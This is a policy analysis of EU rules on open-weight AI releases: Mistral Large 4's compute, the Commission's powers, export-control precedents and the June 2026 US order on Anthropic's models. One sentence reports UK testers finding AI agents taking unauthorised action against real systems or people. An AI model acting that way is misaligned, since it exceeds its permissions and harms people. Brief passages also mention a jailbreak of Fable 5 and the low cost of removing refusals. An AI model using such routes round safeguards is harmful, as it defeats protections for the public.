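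In October 2026 Mistral could easily make the second argument, because stronger Chinese weights were already public. Under a withholding agreement, the argument would fail once a European model overtook the Chinese models released earlier, because its developer could no longer say that attackers had something better. The same release would then be harder to justify under European law because the US and China had stopped releasing weights.

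### Did Large 4 cross 10^25 FLOP?

According to News.at, Mistral's documents do not show how it classifies Large 4 under the Act. This does not suggest that Mistral considers the model exempt, because a company notifies the Commission, not the public. Outsiders can estimate the model's training compute in two ways.

The hardware gives the better estimate. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* puts Mistral's cluster at about 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips. With the lower figure of 3,800, two months of training come to

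3,800 × 60 × 86,400 seconds = 1.97 × 10^10 chip-seconds.

To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, each chip would have to average

10^25 ÷ (1.97 × 10^10) = 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

Nvidia rates a chip of this type at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Mistral would therefore have crossed the threshold if it got only a fifth of the rated speed. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, an earlier model that is also a mixture of experts, imply that it got about 35 percent of its chips' 16-bit rating.

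After the preview, Mistral ran three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers, before it published the weights (Mac4Ever's *Mistral Large 4*). Those weeks count towards the threshold because it applies to cumulative compute. The table shows the total with and without them, assuming that Mistral used all 3,800 chips throughout.

| Share of rated 16-bit speed | 60 days | 81 days |
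|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

There are arguments for both the upper and lower rows. An experienced team should get 30 percent or more out of ordinary training, and 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips run at twice the speed, would raise the total. Reinforcement learning is less efficient because the chips spend much of the time generating answers and waiting for results. Mistral relied on it heavily. According to Journal du Net, the company built a system that produced hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for the model.

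The other estimate multiplies six by the active weights and the number of training tokens. Reports on the preview gave 49 billion active weights, which means Mistral would have needed

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) = 3.4 × 10^13,

or about 34 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. With the 52 billion listed for the published model, the figure is 32 trillion. Mistral does not say how many it used, and it has a general policy of not discussing its training datasets, as Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records. Other developers' choices leave the question open. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. A run the size of DeepSeek's would put Large 4 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, and one the size of Alibaba's would put it slightly above.

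However, the formula as used here covers only the initial training on text, not reinforcement learning. If Mistral used just 15 trillion tokens, either its chips ran at less than a tenth of their rated speed or it spent much of the two months on reinforcement learning, which would add to the total. Large 4 therefore more likely than not exceeded 10^25 FLOP, with a total between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. The margin is narrow enough that Mistral's own records could show a total below 10^25.

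According to Lexis+, Epoch AI estimates that Mistral's older Large 2 was already above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Large 2 used all of its 123 billion weights for every token, so each token took more than twice as much compute as it does in Large 4.

Large 4's training compute is certainly below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's frontier-model law. To reach that in 60 days, every chip would have had to run at its full 8-bit rating without a pause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) also places Mistral below the Californian threshold, using estimates made before Large 4 came out. If a withholding agreement adopted 10^26 FLOP as its release threshold, Mistral could more than triple its training compute and still publish freely anywhere.

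### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fining providers, since 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software but did not delay the power to fine model providers, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.

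Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, and it acts through the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them themselves, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The French government therefore can neither block a Mistral release under these rules nor stop the Commission from enforcing them against one. To block a release, it would need another law, such as export control.

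The Commission normally starts by asking for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Some concerned safety, security and independent testing, and the Commission has not named their recipients. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It was due to gain 38 more staff for its new enforcement work, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

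Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect similarly strong evidence. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding.

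A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million faces at most €15 million. Mistral raised 200 times that amount from investors in September, and losing access to the EU market would hurt it far more than the fine.

### Before and after the weights are out

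A recall of Large 4 could oblige Mistral to delete its upload and stop serving the model to customers. Because of the model's licence, Mistral could also try to end its agreements with companies that sell access to it. Microsoft was the first cloud provider to sell access, according to Mac4Ever. These steps would remove Large 4 from the most convenient services, but not from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

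The Commission would also struggle to hold anyone responsible for altered copies. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission expects a change to be significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Mayer Brown, 2025). For a model trained on 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute would occupy Mistral's whole cluster for about 20 days. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would probably have none of a provider's duties, though they might break criminal law by using the result. A European laboratory that gave an old Chinese model another large round of training could exceed the threshold and take on those duties.

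The Commission's best chance to restrict an open-weight model comes before the weights are published. Its power to do so applies to models on the market, so a developer that trained in secret and published everything on one day might leave it no time to act. Mistral's Large 4 went on the market on 6 October, when customers could first pay to use the preview, more than three weeks before the weights came out. In that time the Commission could have requested that Mistral keep the weights closed.

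The Commission would have had to act quickly. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2024) gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, although urgent cases can go faster. Ten working days would have taken up two of the three weeks, leaving the Commission one week to test the model, decide that it was too dangerous and draft a request. In practice, the Commission would have needed to start earlier, with the notification or with the report that the Code requires.

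Officials may also lack the will to enforce the Act against frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who calls such enforcement politically fragile. He is thinking mainly of American companies. The obstacle would be different with Mistral, because the Commission would be acting against the only European laboratory near the frontier.

### How free Europeans are to publish

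The Act does not ban open weights at any level of compute or capability. Mistral, a European company, has released Large 4, which was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act would also allow an American or Chinese developer that moved to Europe to publish its models. Moving would hardly change the developer's duties under the Act, which already apply to any model it offers in the EU.

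But this freedom depends on the model being safe enough, and nobody has yet tested it with a very dangerous model. Suppose Mistral trained a model as good at finding unknown software flaws as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Mistral would have to show the AI Office that the risk was acceptable even with the model's safeguards removed. It could argue that defenders would benefit more than attackers, but it could not prove this in advance. The Commission could disagree and ask Mistral to keep the weights closed.

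The Act arguably contains its own release threshold, at the point where a developer can no longer make a credible case that publication is safe. This is separate from the 10^25 line, which triggers duties and not a ban. Where the unwritten threshold falls depends on the developer's criteria and the Commission's willingness to challenge them. The top tier of DeepSeek's policy works similarly, except that in Europe a regulator can overrule the developer. A model that Washington and Beijing would withhold might well exceed Europe's threshold too. Europe could be a haven only for models that exceed the US–China threshold but not its own, if any such models exist.

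Nothing in the Act gives effect to a deal between two foreign states. The Commission would have to base any restriction on risk within the EU, and could not restrict a release just because it defeated the purpose of a US–China agreement. To apply the agreement itself, the EU would have to join it or change its own law.

The agreement could still influence how the Commission reads the existing rules. Signatories of the Code have accepted that they will often need to follow the state of the art in managing risk. If every leading American and Chinese developer kept models above some level closed, the Commission could argue that this had become the state of the art. This is conjecture, and Mistral could reasonably reply that companies withholding models under a treaty obligation are not showing which safety methods work best. But if the Commission wanted to cooperate with Washington, the argument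 would give it a legal basis for doing so without new legislation.

### Britain and Switzerland

A developer that found these rules too strict could consider a nearby country outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. They also found that almost every official body that tests models lacks the power to act on its findings.

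Britain fits this description. Its AI Security Institute has some of the world's most experienced testers. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, it disclosed nineteen cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests. But the institute tests models by agreement with the developers and cannot forbid a release, and Britain has no statute comparable to the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

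Switzerland has none either. In February 2025 its government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adjust existing laws where necessary, instead of copying the EU's Act. It has also supported open release in practice. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula this took

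6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the EU's line but within a factor of three of the likely figure for Large 4.

A company that moved to London or Zurich could still fall under the AI Act. Recital 97 lists direct download as one way to place a model on the EU market, so the Act would normally cover weights on a public site that people in the EU can access. The developer could exclude the EU in its licence, as Meta did for the image-reading models in its Llama 4 family. That might settle the developer's legal position, but people in the EU could still obtain a copy.

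The company would mainly gain the freedom to ignore requests from the Commission. Mistral can't ignore them, because its headquarters, data centres and many of its customers are in the EU. A British or Swiss developer with no EU customers or assets could, but it would have to give up the largest market nearby. A laboratory funded by research grants might accept that more readily than one that has just promised its investors rapid growth.

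## Encryption software and bird-flu research: two earlier disputes over publication in Europe

The AI Act gives national governments no power to block the release of a model, but they have export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology leave a country. Putting a file online for anyone to download can count as an export. Two earlier disputes tested whether such controls could stop publication in Europe. In the 1990s, Europeans published American encryption software that the US government did not want exported. In 2012, the Dutch government made a virologist apply for an export licence before he could publish a paper on bird flu.

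### How PGP left the United States

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave owners of home computers very strong encryption. US law classed such software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. But PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in January 1996.

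Printing the code in a book offered a legal way out. The State Department had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but had refused permission for a disk containing the same code. Zimmermann decided to print PGP's code as a book that readers could scan, and to ask the department for the same ruling. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

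MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book in 1995. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, because the State Department had not yet ruled on it, but international booksellers seemed to ignore the warning. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described a project at the University of Bremen to rebuild the program by scanning the pages.

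PGP 5.0 took the same route in 1997. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most controls on encryption exports, and its regulations did not restrict printed source code. Zimmermann's company published the code in June, in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages. The Norwegian privacy activist Ståle Schumacher and others bought the books and took them to Norway for scanning, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers corrected the scanned text, finishing at a hackers' gathering in the Netherlands that August, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*. The code then appeared on a University of Oslo website. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) said press reports did not make clear whether an American court had approved the method.

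The Irish Times also reported that someone had already put a copy of PGP 5.0 on a Dutch server, presumably after exporting it illegally. Europeans who only wanted to run the program could have used that copy, but the scanned version was one that companies and universities could use and host without worrying about where it came from. Stolen American weights would pose the same problem in Europe today. People would share them, but a company like Mistral could not build a business on them.

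### GnuPG and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Schumacher's volunteers had only moved an American program to Europe, but other programmers wrote a new one. In 1997 Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project to develop free software, urged European programmers to write a replacement for PGP, because export law made it hard for Americans to do so. The German programmer Werner Koch published the first version of GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG) that December.

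In June 1999 the German cabinet decided not to restrict encryption software. It wanted German companies to be able to protect themselves from industrial espionage, and German encryption firms to be able to compete abroad. The economics ministry then paid for documentation and a Windows version of the encryption program GnuPG. Germany, a close American ally, was funding a program that made an American export control less effective.

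The United States had meanwhile sought common limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods and technology with military uses. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to restrict exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, according to IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*. PGP used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) times as many attempts as trying every 64-bit key.

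The members did not restrict software "in the public domain", which in export-control law means software that anyone may pass on, even if it is still under copyright. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, concluded that at least the free version of PGP remained outside the controls. The GNU Project had feared a ban on exporting free encryption software but called this a false alarm after reading the text. It kept preparing for a stricter version because the United States was still seeking one.

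The 1998 agreement therefore restricted companies that sold encryption much more than volunteers who gave it away. A withholding agreement for AI would do the reverse, because companies could still sell access to closed models.

In January 2000 the United States gave up most of its controls. Companies could export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and people could post publicly available source code once they had told the Commerce Department where to find it. The Wassenaar members later dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products, and the United States adopted that change in June 2002, according to the Federal Register (2002).

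European publication was only one reason for this retreat. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the constitution protected source code as speech, although the ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case.

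The commercial pressure would be weaker with AI. American companies lost foreign customers because of encryption controls, while a withholding agreement would spare OpenAI and Anthropic competition from free American and Chinese models. Companies that publish open models and many of their users would object, but the largest sellers of closed models would have little reason to join them.

### France's restrictions at home

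Other European governments did not share Germany's view. In September 1998, the OECD compiled an inventory of its members' controls on the import, export and domestic use of encryption. Many governments were reviewing their rules at the time.

France had the strictest encryption rules in western Europe. A 1990 law required government authorisation for encryption. Even after reforms in 1996 and 1998, people could freely use only keys of up to 40 bits. For longer keys, they needed approval or an approved service that kept a copy of the key for the authorities. Someone in Paris who downloaded PGP from Oslo and encrypted private mail with it was probably breaking French law.

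Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced a change of course in January 1999, and two months later the government raised the limit to 128 bits. Parliament freed the use of encryption entirely in 2004. Because Mistral is French, the French government matters more than any other to a European haven. Its record on encryption suggests that its support for open publication can't be taken for granted and can change within months.

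### The licence for Fouchier's paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A strain that spread through the air might cause a pandemic. Fouchier wanted to publish his methods in the American journal *Science*. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that he leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiment.

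The debate in the United States surprised the Dutch government, and officials thought an export licence was the only tool they had. The EU's controls on dual-use items already covered dangerous bird-flu viruses and the technology needed to produce them. Officials argued that Fouchier's methods were such technology, and that he would be exporting them by sending the manuscript to *Science*. No European government had required an export licence for a scientific manuscript before.

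Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then did so under protest. Otherwise he might have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

At the end of March the American advisers changed their minds and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing a revised version. The Dutch government therefore never had to choose between its own scientist and a continuing American objection, and nobody knows whether it would have refused the licence if the advisers had still been opposed.

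The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, because it did not accept that researchers needed a licence to publish. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). They also rejected Fouchier's argument that his experiments were basic research and therefore exempt. Dutch scientists would need a licence to publish similar H5N1 studies in future, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

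On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, which in the judges' view left no dispute to settle. They said the lower court should never have taken up the case, and they did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The government lost a favourable precedent, but the medical center failed to overturn the licence requirement. To get a ruling on that question, someone would probably have to challenge the refusal of a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

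The Dutch government allowed publication about four months after the American recommendation. A similar wait would matter more to an AI developer than it did to Fouchier, because another four months on top of the existing European lag would make a new Mistral model noticeably less useful at release.

### What EU law controls now

Regulation 2021/821 has since replaced the regulation that the Dutch officials used, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. The new regulation applies directly in every member state, but national authorities decide on licences and punish violations. Anyone who makes listed software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an exporter. A developer that put a listed file on a public website would therefore be exporting it, even if the server were in Paris.

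Annex I to the regulation lists the controlled items and has no general entry for model weights. It does cover software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. A general-purpose model like Mistral Large 4 is not specially designed for that. The variant that Mistral built for penetration testing comes closer to fitting the description, although lawyers could dispute whether weights count as software.

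The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" from its controls on the transfer of listed technology. It also exempts software in the public domain.

Basic scientific research means work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A company that trains a model to sell to banks and security firms could hardly claim this exemption. A university might, if it trained a model to study how such models learn, but the EU does not exempt universities simply for being universities. In the regulation's recitals, it recognises their commitment to the free exchange of ideas but also asks governments to make academics more aware of the rules where necessary.

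The public-domain exemption covers information that someone has already made available without restricting how others pass it on, so it applies to weights that thousands of people have downloaded but not to unreleased weights. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as controlled even though publication would have put it in the public domain. If authorities read the exemption the same way for a listed model, the developer would need a licence to publish it, but people could freely host and copy it afterwards. Mistral could then need a licence to release its next flagship model, even though European sites could keep old Chinese weights online without one.

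### Could a member state list model weights?

A member state could add model weights to its own list of controlled items. National governments may impose additional controls on dual-use items, according to Global Sanctions. Article 9 of the regulation allows this for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or to protect human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023, after American pressure, to require licences for some of ASML's chip-making machines, and France used it in 2024 to list quantum computers and some chip technology.

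The French government could therefore require a licence for weights above some level of capability, and would have to notify the European Commission and the other member states. Germany would not automatically have to follow, but its authorities could require a licence for an item on the French list if they told the exporter that the item's use might threaten public security or human rights. A French developer could still supply the weights to customers inside the EU but could not post them publicly, because people outside the EU could download them.

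A French list could also leave out the public-domain exemption, which belongs to Annex I. If the government wanted to stop open releases, it could explicitly require a licence to publish the weights, which would avoid the argument about what counts as already public.

A government that wanted to act faster could use the regulation's catch-all clause. To require a licence for an unlisted item, national authorities need only send the exporter a letter saying that someone may use it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military purposes. But the clause assumes a particular use, which is hard to show for a file that anyone can download for any purpose. It would fit a model with proven biological abilities better than one that was merely very capable.

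The Commission may update Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in export-control groups or treaties, so it could not add model weights just because Washington and Beijing wanted it to. A bilateral US–China deal would not qualify unless a European state joined. If European governments did join, the Commission could list the weights without proposing a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council could object. Washington could also turn to the Wassenaar Arrangement, as it did in 1998. But that group decides by consensus, and its members include Russia but not China, so it looks like a poor place to extend a US–China agreement.

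Any European control would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers", and Article 13 protects scientific research from constraint. A government may restrict these rights by law if the restriction is proportionate, serves a recognised public interest and preserves their essence.

European courts have not yet decided whether model weights are expression. A paper that explains how to train a model certainly is. Weights are a harder case because people don't write them and can't read them as text, although researchers study them to learn how models work. A government would find it easier to defend a ban on publishing one dangerous set of weights than a ban on describing how the developer trained the model. Judges might still ask why a staged release or supervised access for researchers would not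 be enough. They would also expect evidence, beyond the US–China agreement itself, that the model was dangerous.

### The American control that spared published weights

The United States introduced its own export control on weights in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies needed permission to send a closed model's weights to a broad set of countries if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, did not think any existing model met the criteria yet, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

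The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) exempted open-weight models from its licence requirement. The rule's security guidelines for data centres stated separately that nothing in them should prevent the intentional publication of weights. The bureau also exempted any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one, as measured by training compute. If a developer anywhere had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported, without a licence, the weights of any closed model trained with fewer.

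This was sensible, since guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download stronger ones. It also meant that a large enough European release would have loosened the controls on American companies, much as it would loosen a treaty modelled on DeepSeek's release policy.

Under the rule, the bureau also claimed authority over weights trained outside the United States if the developer used advanced chips subject to American export law. A European company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have had to follow American rules when it exported the weights, although an exception for close allies would have covered many of its transfers. Published weights were exempt, which gave such a company a small reason to publish.

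To enforce a withholding agreement, Washington could revive this control and drop the exemption for published weights. Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, so American officials could then claim authority over its next flagship model. Mistral could not rely on the First Amendment, which helped the encryption movement, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. American officials would still struggle to enforce the rule in Paris unless they could threaten to cut off something Mistral needed from the United States.

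Companies never had to comply with the 2025 control, because the Trump administration announced two days before its main deadline, in May of that year, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips formally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American officials had already shown that they could act without the control in June, when they restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest closed models through an unpublished letter, as Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes.

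### Why AI is a harder case than encryption

PGP could be written and run on an ordinary computer, using methods that mathematicians had already published. When American law restricted PGP, Koch could start a replacement at home without needing anything that Washington could withhold. A European developer that wanted to replace a withheld American or Chinese model would need thousands of advanced chips for months, and governments can control chips much more easily than they can control programmers.

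Weights are also far too large to leave a country as a book. If a printer used two characters for each of Large 4's 1.05 × 10^12 bytes and fitted 5,000 characters on a page, the model would fill

1.05 × 10^12 × 2 ÷ 5,000 = 4.2 × 10^8 pages,

or 840,000 volumes as thick as those that Schumacher scanned. An American developer who wanted to publish through Europe would have to send the file over a network or on disks. The State Department was willing to forbid disks even when it let the printed code go.

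Governments also feared different things in the two disputes. Encryption made messages harder for them to read, but it also protected their own companies, and by 1999 Germany thought the protection mattered more. Fouchier's paper raised the prospect of a pandemic, and within months the Dutch government demanded a licence. A model very good at finding software flaws falls between the two, because it helps both defenders and attackers. If it could also help someone make a dangerous virus, a European government would be much more likely to react as the Dutch did.

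The Dutch government risked little by requiring a licence, which delayed one paper from a hospital laboratory that partly depended on American research money. The French government would be holding back the main product of Mistral, a company it has promoted as a national champion. It would also have to write the control first, whereas H5N1 was already on the export control list when Fouchier submitted his paper. But a ministerial order could do that quickly, so Mistral's protection against a French export control is mainly political.

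## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models: why European firms and governments want open weights

A French minister deciding whether to restrict Mistral's weights would have to consider what France could use instead. Until June 2026, the obvious substitutes were the best American models. That month the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide. The shutdown gave Europeans an example of what they could lose by relying on closed models, and it gave Mistral a new sales argument.

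### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. The US government had helped test it, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

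Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic believed the immediate cause of the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

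Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, and others doubted that it applied. Anthropic's customers only use its models remotely, and the experts said American export rules do not control remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

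The power would apply more naturally to weights than it did to Fable 5, because a company that sends a file of weights to Paris is exporting something in the ordinary sense. Washington could probably stop an American developer from giving an unpublished model to a European partner by sending another letter.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. It can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The next order might also meet less resistance in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that AI companies consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A company with such controls could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans.

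Five Democratic senators criticised the process in a letter to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked which laws the administration was relying on, what standard a model had to meet and how a company could appeal. In the full letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they also warned that customers in the United States and abroad would hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models. As evidence, they pointed to a Chinese laboratory on an American trade blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise shows what investors expected, which is weaker evidence than customers actually switching.

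No such order could have taken an open-weight model away from people who had already downloaded it.

### How Europeans reacted

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. He said the order further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) reported that France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs had warned of an American "kill switch".

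European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos, and preferred that it secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argued that Europe needed several providers, because nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing open weights. The same concern applies to Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek.

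The Commission tried both remedies. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the Commission's action plan of 7 July acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities, and that opaque processes often determine who can use them. At the time, the Commission was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and already had access to a cyber model from OpenAI. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US official behind that initiative, dismissed digital sovereignty as "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

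European companies were slower to change course. Most still put productivity and performance ahead of digital sovereignty, said Francesca Musiani, who studies the subject at France's national research centre, in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. In May, a month before the order, the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecom group Telefónica both signed cloud agreements with Google.

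Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had predicted something like the order. In May he told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". He also advised the French army not to let Mythos scan its software, because the dependence would be almost impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. After the order he called it "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about", in an interview with Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*

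Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, almost double the previous one, according to Newstream's *Evropa může skončit jako digitální kolonie USA a Číny, varuje šéf Mistralu*. The order probably helped, but investors had other reasons to buy into the only European company with competitive language models. The investment is also weak evidence that customers were buying more from Mistral.

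### How Mistral earns money from models it gives away

A company that downloads a Mistral model still needs chips to run it and engineers to adapt it. Mistral sells both, along with permission for certain commercial uses.

Hosting is the simplest of these businesses. Mistral published the weights of Medium 3.5 in April 2026 and also offered the model on its own servers for $1.50 per million tokens of input and $7.50 per million tokens of output, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. The model needs at least four high-end chips. If each rents for $3 an hour, a customer running it continuously would pay

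4 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $8,640 a month.

The same money buys about 1.15 billion output tokens from Mistral. For a customer that needs fewer, paying Mistral is usually cheaper than running the free weights itself, even before staff costs. The licence matters because rival hosts could undercut Mistral on price.

Large customers also pay Mistral to adapt models to their work and install them privately. Manufacturing is its biggest market, with clients such as Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. They use its technology to design aircraft and reduce machine downtime. A manufacturer can run the model on its own premises, so it doesn't have to send confidential designs to an outside server.

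Mistral's licences require some large companies to sign a contract before using its models. For Devstral 2, a coding model released in December 2025, Mistral AI grants no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue ($240 million a year). They must buy a licence, which Mistral may refuse, or use its hosting. The same condition applies to modified versions. According to Merien, Large 4's licence restricts only the sale of access, so Airbus could run the model for its own engineers without paying, but a cloud company would have to pay to rent it out.

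These terms can restrain companies that Mistral can sue. They do little to stop a host in a country where European courts have no influence, and nothing to stop criminals. They also limit the independence that open weights offer. No government can switch off a copy of Devstral 2 on a manufacturer's server, but a large manufacturer needs Mistral's consent to use it legally.

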